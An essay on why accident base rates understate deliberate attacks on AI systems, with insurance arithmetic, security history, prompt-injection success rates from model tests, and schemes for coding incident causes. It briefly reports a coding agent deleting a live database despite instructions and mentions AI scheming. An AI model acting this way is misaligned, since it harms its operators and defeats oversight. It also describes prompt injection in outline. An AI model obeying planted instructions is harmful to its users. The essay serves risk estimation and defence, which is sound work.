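# Why accident base rates mislead about deliberately caused AI failures

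## Accidents, attacks and what a base rate measures

A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of activity in a defined group of cases, such as house fires per thousand insured homes in a year or wrong answers per million questions to a chatbot. Insurers, safety engineers and companies that run AI systems often start from such a rate when they estimate how much harm a system will do, because they can count past failures. The failures recorded in ordinary use are mostly accidents. But people also attack AI systems, and an attacker chooses what to send, whom to target and when. Actuaries, security engineers and analysts of terrorism have all had to work out how much they can learn about deliberate harm from records that contain little or none of it.

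In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to approve refunds for an online shop. Each year the agent handles 1,000,000 ordinary requests, meaning those from customers who are not trying to cheat. It wrongly pays 20 of them, at an average of $100 each.

Insurers have standard words for these numbers. Exposure is the amount of activity over which they count events. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, give the usual units: one house insured for one year in home insurance, hundreds of dollars of annual payroll in US workers' compensation. For the refund agent the obvious unit is one request. Frequency is the number of events divided by the exposure, here 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. Severity is the average size of the loss once an event has happened, here $100. Multiplying the three gives the loss to expect in a year:

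expected loss = exposure × failure rate × average loss

For the refund agent, that is 1,000,000 × 0.00002 × $100, or $2,000. Werner and Modlin's example has 2,000,000 exposures, 100,000 claims and $300 million in losses, so the frequency is 5%, the severity is $3,000 and the cost per exposure is $150. Insurers call the cost per exposure the pure premium, the part of the price that covers only losses.

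An expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing $2 million also has an expected loss of $2,000 a year, but the company could pay for 20 mistaken refunds out of petty cash and might not survive losing $2 million. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls probability times consequence a simple but insufficient definition of risk because a cautious decision maker gives extra weight to the extremes.

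The formula doesn't refer to next year, so anyone who uses last year's rate as a forecast is assuming that future cases will resemble past ones. The actuaries Werner and Modlin allow historical costs into a price only so far as they help to estimate future costs, and they list reasons to adjust them first, including inflation, new laws and a change in the mix of business. The assumption can fail even without an attacker. Paté-Cornell gives the example of the BP well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, where the crew had seen several near misses and hoped that, since no catastrophe had happened yet, none would happen while they were on duty.

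Forecasting from a past rate also requires that the cases do not respond to the estimate. An insurer's belief that fires are rare does not make a roof more flammable. A customer who mistakenly picks the wrong reason code on a refund form does not know the agent's error rate and has no use for it, but someone trying to defraud the shop would find it very useful.

### Accidental and deliberate failure

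An accidental failure is a harmful AI failure that nobody tried to cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a stricter definition, under which the developers must also have had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. The looser definition works better for counting because it includes unintended failures that result from carelessness, such as a wrong refund caused by sloppy testing. A deliberate failure is a harmful AI failure that a person set out to cause or exploit.

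Two cases from the summer of 2025 show the difference between an accident and an attack. In the accident, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. A few weeks earlier, researchers had demonstrated an attack in which a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data even if the user clicked on nothing in the message. No harm to a customer was documented. Both cases are in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog assembled from public disclosures about AI agents. Of its 487 records, 110 concern attacks or attempted attacks in the wild and 92 concern failures with no adversary. Most of the others are vulnerabilities that researchers found and reported. These counts don't show that attacks are more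 common than accidents, because nobody knows the exposure, which is the number of agent runs, honest or hostile, behind each count.

An attacker may be an outsider, such as a customer who hides the sentence "this refund has already been approved" in a complaint about a broken kettle. An attacker may also be an insider who misuses access that the organization gave them, such as a support worker who edits the agent's rules to benefit a cousin with an account at the shop. Investigators can rarely tell from the damage alone which of these happened, or whether anybody attacked at all. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* illustrates this with a server that goes offline. The outage looks much the same whether the cause is a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

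Attacking an AI system also differs from using one as a tool against somebody else. Hoffmann (2025) separates the two in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of the AI Incident Database, which is a public collection of reported harms. When state-backed hackers used ChatGPT to help with phishing, the victims were the people who received the messages, and the software may have worked as designed. In that case, a log of the system's errors would not include the incident. When a fraudster talks the refund agent into paying, the agent has failed and its owner bears the loss. Hoffmann notes that the two can overlap, since people often attack a model's safeguards to misuse it.

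The line between accident and attack matters to insurers, too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that people who cause harm can insure against their accidents but not against their own intentional attacks. Some safety engineers already set separate risk limits for the two. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that limits the probability of harm arising without human malice to 1 in 20,000. It splits that limit equally between honest mistakes and an AI agent's own scheming, which is hard to classify as either accident or attack.

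### Satan's computer

Computer security has had a name for this contrast since 1995. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which a cash machine or a pay-TV decoder establishes whom it is dealing with. Such a protocol is hard to get right, even though it may have only two to five messages, because an opponent can alter them at will. The programmer is in effect working with a computer that gives answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment." Anderson and Needham called this Satan's computer, in contrast to Murphy's, where things go wrong without anyone intending it. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, later described the difference in the terms most people now use, contrasting random faults with an intelligent and malicious adversary.

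One of their cases is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work at night while the mainframe was busy, so it stored each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip. The machine decrypted the PIN and compared it with what the customer typed, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder wrote someone else's account number onto his own card, typed his own PIN and took the other person's money. He then taught the trick to others. Honest customers do not re-encode their cards, so the bank could have studied any number of honest withdrawals without seeing this failure.

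A protocol's age is also weak evidence that it is secure. Anderson and Needham report that one published protocol went twelve years before anyone noticed a disastrous flaw, and another, which Needham had helped to design, went seventeen. But an attacker doesn't need to be brilliant. In the surveys of banking systems and utility meters that they cite, most real security failures came from people exploiting ordinary blunders in design and management.

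Checksums are a numerical example of the same thing. A checksum is a short value that the sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. Suppose the checksum is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. If noise on the line scrambles the message, the chance that the scrambled version matches its checksum is roughly 1 in 4.3 billion. An engineer could watch the line for years and never see an error get through. Now suppose a forger changes $1,000 to $3,000, runs the same public formula on the new message and attaches the result. The receiver's check passes every time. The formula and the line are unchanged, but the check's failure rate has gone from almost zero to 100% because someone is now choosing the errors.

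In *Computer Data Authentication* (1985), a US federal standard, the National Bureau of Standards rejected ordinary error-detecting codes because they are designed to catch random errors rather than deliberate changes. It specified a code that depends on a secret key instead. A forger without the key cannot feasibly compute the right value for an altered message, but someone inside the organization who holds the key can, so the standard requires that the key be protected. Schäfer's university lecture on network security, *Modification Check Values* (2025), begins with the same distinction between random errors and deliberate changes.

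### When a pooled rate misleads

Base rates are still useful when there are attackers. Suppose the refund agent received 100 fraudulent requests last year on top of the million honest ones, and paid 10 of the fraudulent ones. The company then made 30 wrong payments in 1,000,100 requests, or about 30 per million. This pooled rate, which counts accidents and attacks together, correctly describes last year. If the customers, the fraudsters and their tricks are the same next year, the rate will be about right again, and an accountant can budget from it.

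A pooled rate misleads when attacks are missing from the record, when the mix of causes changes, or when attackers react to defenses.

Attacks can be missing from a record because nobody has tried one yet or because nobody noticed. For example, a fraudulent refund that fools the agent may be logged as a valid one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in a benign version and again with a single hazard added. When the hazard was hostile instructions planted in the agent's surroundings, the agents followed them in 11.1% of runs. The rate in the benign version was 0.0%, and more benign runs would not have changed it, because there were no planted instructions to follow. The zero therefore gave no information about what would happen if someone planted them. The 11.1% is an average over test conditions that the researchers built, so it does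 not measure how often anyone will plant such instructions in real life. Public records also have gaps. Hoffmann found that most attacks on AI systems in the incident database took place in experiments and led to no real-world harm, and the database depends on what journalists choose to report.

The mix of causes can change while every separate rate stays put. Write *h* for the share of requests that are hostile, *a* for the failure rate on honest requests and *s* for the share of hostile requests that succeed. Then

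pooled rate = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *s*

For the refund agent, *a* is 0.002% and *s* is 10%. If word spreads and fraudsters send 1,000 requests instead of 100, the agent pays 100 of them and the pooled rate rises from 30 to about 120 per million, although the agent is no worse at handling either kind of request. Losses grow by a larger factor than the rate if fraudsters ask for more than confused customers do. Suppose each successful fraud costs $1,000, which puts last year's losses at $12,000. A forecast from the pooled rate and average loss would again be about $12,000, but actual losses would be $102,000.

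Kumar and colleagues' registry has a version of the mix problem. Someone suffered real harm in 38% of all the records, but that figure combines two very different groups. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks and no-adversary failures, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers publish another hundred demonstrations next year, the percentage will fall without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to treat the 38% as a measure of the risk of deploying an agent.

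Reaction to defenses is the hardest of the three to handle, because acting on an estimate can make it wrong. When attackers notice a safeguard, they wait, pick a less protected target, spend more, or change their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. An attacker whom the agent turns away can usually try again, and if the shop sends every refund above $500 to a human reviewer, it should expect requests for $490. If a rival shop tightens its checks, some of the rival's fraudsters may come over, and the shop's losses will rise although it has changed nothing. Attackers can also move away from the shop, so that last year's rate overstates the danger. Perhaps the worst case is a manager who sees 20 errors per million, concludes that human review is a waste of money and abolishes it, which makes the agent worth attacking for the first time.

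NIST therefore has analysts estimate the likelihood of events without an adversary from historical evidence and other data. For attacks, they typically assess the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. The refund company has good historical evidence from a million requests, but its log contains no information about who wants free refunds, how skilled they are, or whether they are targeting the company.

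## Testing whether a benign failure rate says anything about attacks

The refund company has counted 20 wrong payments in a million honest requests and wants to know what that implies about fraud. Customers sent those requests because their kettles were broken or their parcels were late, without caring which requests the agent handles badly, so the log is roughly a random sample of what honest customers ask for. A fraudster looks for requests the agent handles badly. He sends one, sees what the agent does, changes the wording and sends another, and he can stop at the first one that works.

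Sampling estimates the share of requests that fail. Searching shows whether a failing request exists and how much work it takes to find. A failure can be very rare among ordinary requests and still be easy to find by searching. Suppose one in every billion possible complaints would trick the agent into paying. If honest customers send a million requests a year and hit on those complaints only by chance, they would do so about once in a thousand years. A fraudster with a decent guess at what persuades the agent might find one in an afternoon.

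### What a clean record can rule out

The true failure rate could be above zero even if the log contains no failures. If each request fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent requests all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* cases with no failures, 3/*n* is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the agent has handled 30,000 refunds on gift cards without a mistake, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

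The bound holds only for cases drawn the same way as the ones in the log. Thirty thousand honest gift-card refunds can be used to bound the failure rate only for honest gift-card refunds. If the company has never seen a crafted request, *n* is zero for crafted requests, and it cannot compute a bound for them.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of deliberate attacks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests them against prompt injection, an attack that plants hostile instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page. It publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies each new model. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a July 2026 news report in The Decoder on the card for Claude Opus 5, gives an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but by the rule of three it is also compatible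 with a true rate of up to 2.3%. That bound holds only for attacks similar in skill and kind to the 129 tested, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has spent months studying the finished product.

OpenAI added a similar caution to its own tests of whether a model behaves as intended, writing in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

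### Five hundred tries

An honest customer usually asks once, while a fraudster can keep asking. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At the refund agent's benign failure rate of 0.00002, the formula gives about a 1% chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds, which a manager could reasonably accept. But that rate applies to honest requests, and a fraudster sends crafted ones. The agent in the earlier example paid 10% of fraudulent requests. Even if it has since improved and pays only 1% of crafted ones, so that *p* is 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is 99.3%. An even chance of success takes 69 tries at this rate, compared with almost 35,000 at the benign rate.

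The formula also shows why limiting attempts helps. If the shop blocks an account after ten refund requests, the chance of a success from that account falls to 9.6%, though the fraudster can get more attempts by opening fifty accounts.

Both calculations treat every try as independent, which is wrong after the first success, because the fraudster will reuse wording that works. Five hundred independent tries at 1% would produce about five wrong payments. But if the first success comes on the hundredth try, which is the average wait, and the same wording then works half the time, the remaining 400 tries produce about 200 wrong payments rather than four. He can also sell the wording to other people, as the cash-machine thief passed on his trick. Accidents can repeat too, if a software bug affects every customer with a certain type of order, but customers aren't trying to place that type of order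 as often as possible.

### Random noise and chosen changes

Researchers studied this difference in image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "dog" to a picture. The work is old, and the classifiers were much simpler than current models, but in the simplest case we can calculate exactly how much an attacker gains by choosing the input.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and labels the image "cat" if the total is above a threshold. An image with *d* pixel values is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and the threshold is a flat boundary through that space. If the image is a distance *m* from the boundary, an attacker who knows the weights needs a change of length *m*, because he can move the image straight toward the boundary.

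Random noise instead shifts each of the *d* values independently by a typical amount *σ*. By Pythagoras, the total length of the change is about *σ*√*d*. Most of the change runs parallel to the boundary, and the part that points at the boundary has a typical size of only *σ*. For the noise to have a reasonable chance (about 16%) of carrying the image across, *σ* has to be as large as *m*, which makes the length of the whole change *m*√*d*. Random noise must therefore be about √*d* times larger than a chosen change. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so *d* is 150,528 and √*d* is about 388. An engineer who tests such a classifier with noise could find that it still classifies images correctly after changes hundreds of times larger than the one that would make it fail.

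That sounds like a case for ignoring random tests altogether. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the same geometry backwards and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. If the boundary is flat, the error rate under noise determines how far away the boundary is:

distance to the nearest error = −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

*μ* is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. For the small images in the paper's example, which have 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A tester who never looked for an attack could therefore predict from this error rate that one existed and roughly how small it was.

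Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested several image networks, using a standard search procedure to find the nearest error they could to each test image. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. Training a network to withstand errors in noise generally helped with deliberately induced errors, and vice versa. They concluded that both kinds of error were signs of the same weakness.

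Ford and colleagues tested networks on data with added random noise rather than on ordinary data, and they set the noise at a level where the networks failed about 1% of the time. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared attacks with ordinary test errors on an artificial visual task for which they knew the right answer everywhere. With almost unlimited training data, the test errors sat close to the true border between the classes, where people also find the task hard. Errors found by an attack turned up almost everywhere and were often blatant. But when Kindermans and Staats limited the attacker to the kind of images that the task itself produces, 90% of the attack errors disappeared, and the rest looked like ordinary mistakes on difficult cases.

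Benign data can inform an estimate of attacks when the attacker is confined to the inputs that ordinary users send. If the refund form consisted of drop-down menus with 400 possible combinations, the company could test every one, and a fraudster would have nothing else to choose from. Once the form accepts free text and photos, a fraudster can send inputs that the company hasn't tested. Random tests that deliberately stress the system can also help, if someone has checked, as Ford and colleagues did, that failures under stress track failures under attack for that type of system.

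Each of the 20 wrong payments in the log was caused by a request that anyone who learns of it can copy. A bad record in ordinary use is therefore good evidence that a system is easy to attack, though a spotless record is only weak evidence that attacks would be hard.

### How failures cluster in current models

Current models still make mistakes without an attacker causing them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times. They had kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores are not failure rates for everyday use. The scores are more useful for seeing how failures are distributed.

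On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models grew under this stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter test.

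The repeated-attempt formula predicts a gap of this sort but overstates its size. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries. If its errors had occurred at random, it would have completed 16 tries without a mistake only 49% of the time. It did so 80.5% of the time because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. A model that always fails one question and never fails the others has a moderate average error rate but gets very few families wrong.

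That clustering is good for ordinary users, but it also helps anyone looking for failures. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, the models failed on 78 of 108 tries at one variant and on only 11 of 324 tries at the other three. Someone who picks among the four variants at random will see a failure about 21% of the time, but someone who has found the bad variant will see one 72% of the time. They can also use it on different companies' models, since 15 of the 18 models failed on it. Nobody designed that variant as an attack, and the models' owners could have logged many answers to the other three without suspecting a problem.

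### Measured attacks on current models

Most published attack rates for AI agents concern prompt injection. In the indirect form, the attacker puts instructions in an email, document or code repository for the agent to read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this form through a large public competition. Their co-authors came from the security firm Gray Swan, three AI developers and government institutes in the US and Britain.

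The most useful tests report attack success by number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, covers the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column below is calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate for a single attempt and *k* is the number of attempts.

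| Model and test | Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | |
| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | |
| | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than the formula predicts. This is probably again because failures cluster, with some targets or attacks much easier than others, which can't be seen from an average. Suppose that half of all schemes against the refund agent can never work and the other half work on 2% of tries. The average is still 1%, but someone who sticks with one scheme for 500 tries will now succeed about 50% of the time instead of 99.3%. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate from a single-attempt rate, and it is much better to measure success over as many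 tries as a real attacker could make. The benchmark figures don't show what happens when an attacker abandons a hopeless scheme and moves to another.

Attack success rates also vary widely with the setting. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. In the graphical setting, safeguards around the model lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In tests of a later model, Opus 4.8, an automated attacker that adapted to the model's responses got through on 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, and on 2.09% with safeguards, as VentureBeat also reported. In web browsers, professional testers got through on about 31% of attempts before safeguards engaged. A company that applies the coding figure to a browser agent is making a smaller version of the mistake of applying a benign error rate to fraud.

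OpenAI's results show that the success rate of attacks on a single model can depend heavily on their route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they came directly from the user, and 3.77% of the time when the hostile instructions were in content that the agent was processing. The second rate is about 75 times the first. Both rates come from a test environment, so neither is the probability of a breach in real use.

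Newer models have done better. After 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, the attackers' success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described that model as the company's most robust yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it included. But in tests of coding and computer use without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Resistance to hostile web pages apparently does not guarantee resistance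 to a hostile user. Anthropic has since released another model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures are for older versions.

A low failure rate means little if the attacks were weak. Google explains in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that it tries to make its test attacks as strong as possible because weak ones "do little to inform us" of how susceptible a system is. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests no longer distinguished between them. It trained an automated attacker to look for the remaining failures. Like the refund company's clean gift-card record, a zero on a saturated test is weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do.

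### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

Since failures cluster, a single average *p* is the wrong thing to put into the formula. A better calculation gives each request its own probability:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply once in ten thousand answers. The requests with the highest probability of compliance are rare, so a small test will probably miss them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how high that probability gets in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured it for each test request, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to larger numbers of requests.

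In this pattern, the logarithm of the worst failure probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 test requests makes the refund agent fail once in 10,000 runs, or 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 makes it fail once in 1,000, or 10⁻³. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold increase takes it to −2.25 and the next to about −1.7, so the worst of 100,000 requests should make the agent fail about 2% of the time, 20 times the highest rate in the test.

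Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Their tests included requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An estimate that is too low gives developers a false sense of security.

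A factor of ten is a wide margin for an insurer, but it's far better than recording zero failures and stopping there. The method still relies on sampling, and Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that the people sending them do not adapt. They acknowledged that real adversaries may. The refund company could use the method to estimate how its agent would cope with a hundred times as many honest requests, or a hundred times as many frauds of last year's type, but not what happens when a fraudster reads the agent's replies and adjusts.

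### What carries over from accidents

Besides a failure rate, a record of benign failures may show how much damage each failure did, how long it took someone to notice and how long the repair took. These often depend less than the failure rate does on whether anyone caused the failure deliberately. An estimator can check separately whether each one applies to attacks.

- Severity often carries over, because the damage from a given action depends mostly on what the system has permission to do. A deleted database is just as deleted whether an agent blundered or a saboteur told it to. Check whether an attacker could choose the amount. If he can, as with the refund agent, the payment limit is a better guide to his take than the average honest mistake.

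- Detection time carries over when the alarm depends on the damage. A monthly reconciliation of the shop's bank account will turn up missing money whoever received it. Check whether past accidents came to light because a customer complained. A fraudster won't complain and may cover his tracks, so in that case the time it took to notice accidents is closer to a minimum.

- Recovery time carries over for mechanical work such as restoring a backup or correcting the accounts. Add the time needed to find out how the attacker got in and to close the gap, since a restored system with the same weakness invites a second visit.

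- Frequency does not carry over, unless the attacker can send only inputs that the company has already tested. Replace it with two separate numbers. One is the attempt rate, meaning how many attacks people try in a given period, which depends on how attractive the target is to them. The other is the success rate at a stated level of effort, which has to come from tests in which somebody competent is trying to break the system, and which needs further adjustment before anyone sets a price by it.

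## Sorting incident records by cause

Estimating accidents and attacks separately requires records that distinguish them, as aviation's do. Boeing excludes hostile acts, such as sabotage, hijacking and military action, from its yearly statistics on commercial jet accidents. Its accident rate therefore doesn't include Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) includes the four flights hijacked on September 11, 2001 in its totals but not in its rates.

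Excluding deliberate attacks makes the aviation accident rate more useful to engineers, because better cockpits and pilot training don't prevent missile attacks. It also means that a low accident rate is no evidence of how many people want to attack aircraft or how easily they could.

Aviation can split its record this way because investigators have usually established what happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how people assign responsibility after AI harms, contrasts the NTSB's public database, which rests on extensive investigations by specialist teams, with AI incident databases, which are community efforts. The editors of AI incident databases work mostly from news stories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty, including about the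 cause, is unavoidable.

### Four questions for each incident

Cause coding means assigning each recorded incident to a cause under written rules. Using a single list of causes makes coding harder than necessary, because an entry such as "security failure" combines what broke with whether anybody broke it. Asking four questions and recording the answers separately works better.

Suppose the refund agent pays $480 for a kettle that the shop never sold. The coder first asks who acted. The refund is logged under a customer account, which might belong to an honest person, a fraudster or a support worker's relative. The coder then asks whether that person intended harm. A customer who confused two shops did not, and neither did an engineer who forgot to connect the agent to the order history.

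Then the coder records what part the AI played. The AI was the target if someone manipulated it into paying, a tool if someone used it against a third party, and the actor if it made the payment in response to an ordinary request, with nobody steering it toward the mistake. (An AI system that pursues a harmful aim of its own is also an actor, but "accident" is a poor description of what it did.) The AI can have more than one role in an incident. Finally, the coder records how sure they are of each answer, since they may be certain that $480 is missing but not know why.

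The most important rule is that a cause can be recorded as "unknown", and nobody may change that to "accident" just to make the data tidier. Researchers' demonstrations also need their own label because they are deliberate but rarely harm anyone.

### How existing schemes divide the causes

Hoffmann's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides incidents among six mechanisms. Three are intentional:

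- harm by design, when developers build a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures
- misuse, when a user turns a system to a harmful purpose that its developers did not intend
- attacks on AI systems

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias
- failures of human oversight, when the people who should catch a mistake let it through
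- integration harm, when a system works as intended in an unsuitable setting, such as a Starbucks scheduling program that kept changing workers' shifts at short notice

Hoffmann tried the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether the harm came from design or misuse, because outsiders generally can't see which model is behind a harmful picture or message. Somebody probably meant harm in those cases, but it is unclear whether the developer did or only the user.

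Hoffmann also describes intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard, and treats edge cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. Those cases mostly depend on what a company was thinking when it built or deployed a system, and the default is fair for a public study that names companies. But an estimator who applied the same default to possible attacks would undercount them.

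The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks, has separate fields for entity (whether a human or an AI was the main cause), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). A language model has applied these fields to the incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose *MIT* page gives the totals. Timing barely separates the incidents, since 958 of the 988 happened after deployment. Intent looks more useful, with 416 incidents, or 42%, marked intentional.

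The 42% of incidents labeled intentional include more than attacks, because the scheme defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Its example is an AI that somebody programmed to deceive or to show bias. The entity field also shows that the label covers more than human malice. Only 281 incidents have a human as the main cause, and 8 have neither a human nor an AI. Even if all 289 were intentional, at least 127 intentional incidents must have an AI as their main cause. Attacks on AI systems fall under the "Privacy & Security" domain, which has 76 incidents, or 8%, and also includes systems that leaked personal data without any attack. The domain for malicious actors and misuse has 283, nearly all fraud or disinformation.

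An older CSET scheme in the same database recorded the "probable level of intent." According to the AI Incident Database, coders marked 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. In the MIT version, only 12 of 988 incidents have a value other than intentional or unintentional. The two schemes cover different sets of incidents, so the comparison is loose, but 24% unclear is more plausible than 1% for a record that relies on news stories.

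The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its language model's classifications match expert consensus about as well as two experts' classifications match each other. Its *AI Incident Tracker* also shows a confidence level for each classification. This is useful, but the model can assign very high confidence that a news story describes a malfunction even when the story itself is wrong.

The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor to give policymakers evidence about AI harms. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and in 2025 it published a common reporting framework based on that definition. A shared definition helps countries report the same kinds of events, but it doesn't by itself separate the confused kettle customer from the fraudster, because "use" covers both.

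Cybersecurity divides incidents by cause more cleanly. Verizon, the telecoms company, uses a scheme called VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) for its yearly report on data breaches. VERIS has separate entries for who acted, what they did, what they did it to and how it was affected. The actor may be an outsider, an insider or a business partner. The possible actions include error, misuse and hacking, and the same customer list could leak through any of these three. It is an error if an employee emails the list to the wrong address, misuse if an employee knowingly emails it to a competitor, and hacking if a stranger breaks into the mailbox and takes it.

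VERIS also has fields for the actor's motive and the coder's confidence. Verizon designed it for information security in general, so anyone who uses it for AI incidents has to add a field for whether the AI was the target, tool or actor.

### Why a record full of misuse may contain few attacks

In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Romanosky and Robinson of RAND, a US research institute, surveyed which insurers cover AI losses and counted incidents and lawsuits. They examined 713 public generative-AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 599 of them (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. This category covers false, deceptive or manipulative content, and AI-generated media that impersonate real people. RAND cautions that not all of the incidents have been confirmed.

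Much of this is deliberate, but it is of very little use to the refund company. When criminals clone a young man's voice and phone his grandmother for bail money, the AI is only a tool, as in the ChatGPT phishing. The number of such cases in the database depends on how many criminals make these calls, how many victims come forward and how many journalists write about them. To estimate attacks on refund agents, the company would need to know how many such agents are in use and how often people attack them, and the 599 incidents provide neither number.

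If the count doubled next year, the shop would have one weak reason to worry, because the same image generators can produce a convincing photo of a broken kettle. That affects how many people might attempt fraud and how often they would succeed, but the shop would have to estimate both from other evidence.

The lawsuits are no better for this purpose. Of 249 suits over generative AI, 150 concerned intellectual property or training data. Companies that deploy AI, such as a shop with a refund agent, "barely register in the data yet" (Sellers 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*).

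RAND sorts the incidents and lawsuits into six root causes: model error, security vulnerabilities, information and copyright violations, violations of civil and personal rights, fraud and deception from malicious use, and bad governance. Giving malicious use its own category improves on a single list of malfunctions. The "security vulnerabilities" category is more awkward, because a vulnerability may leak data by accident or let a thief steal it.

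### Fields to add to an insurer's database

Romanosky is also a co-author of a plan for a database that could do better. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to pool public reports with their own customers' data. For each incident they would record:

- a plain summary, the type of system and whether it was in use yet
- the type of harm and the estimated loss
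- the organizations involved and affected
- any root causes that investigators identified
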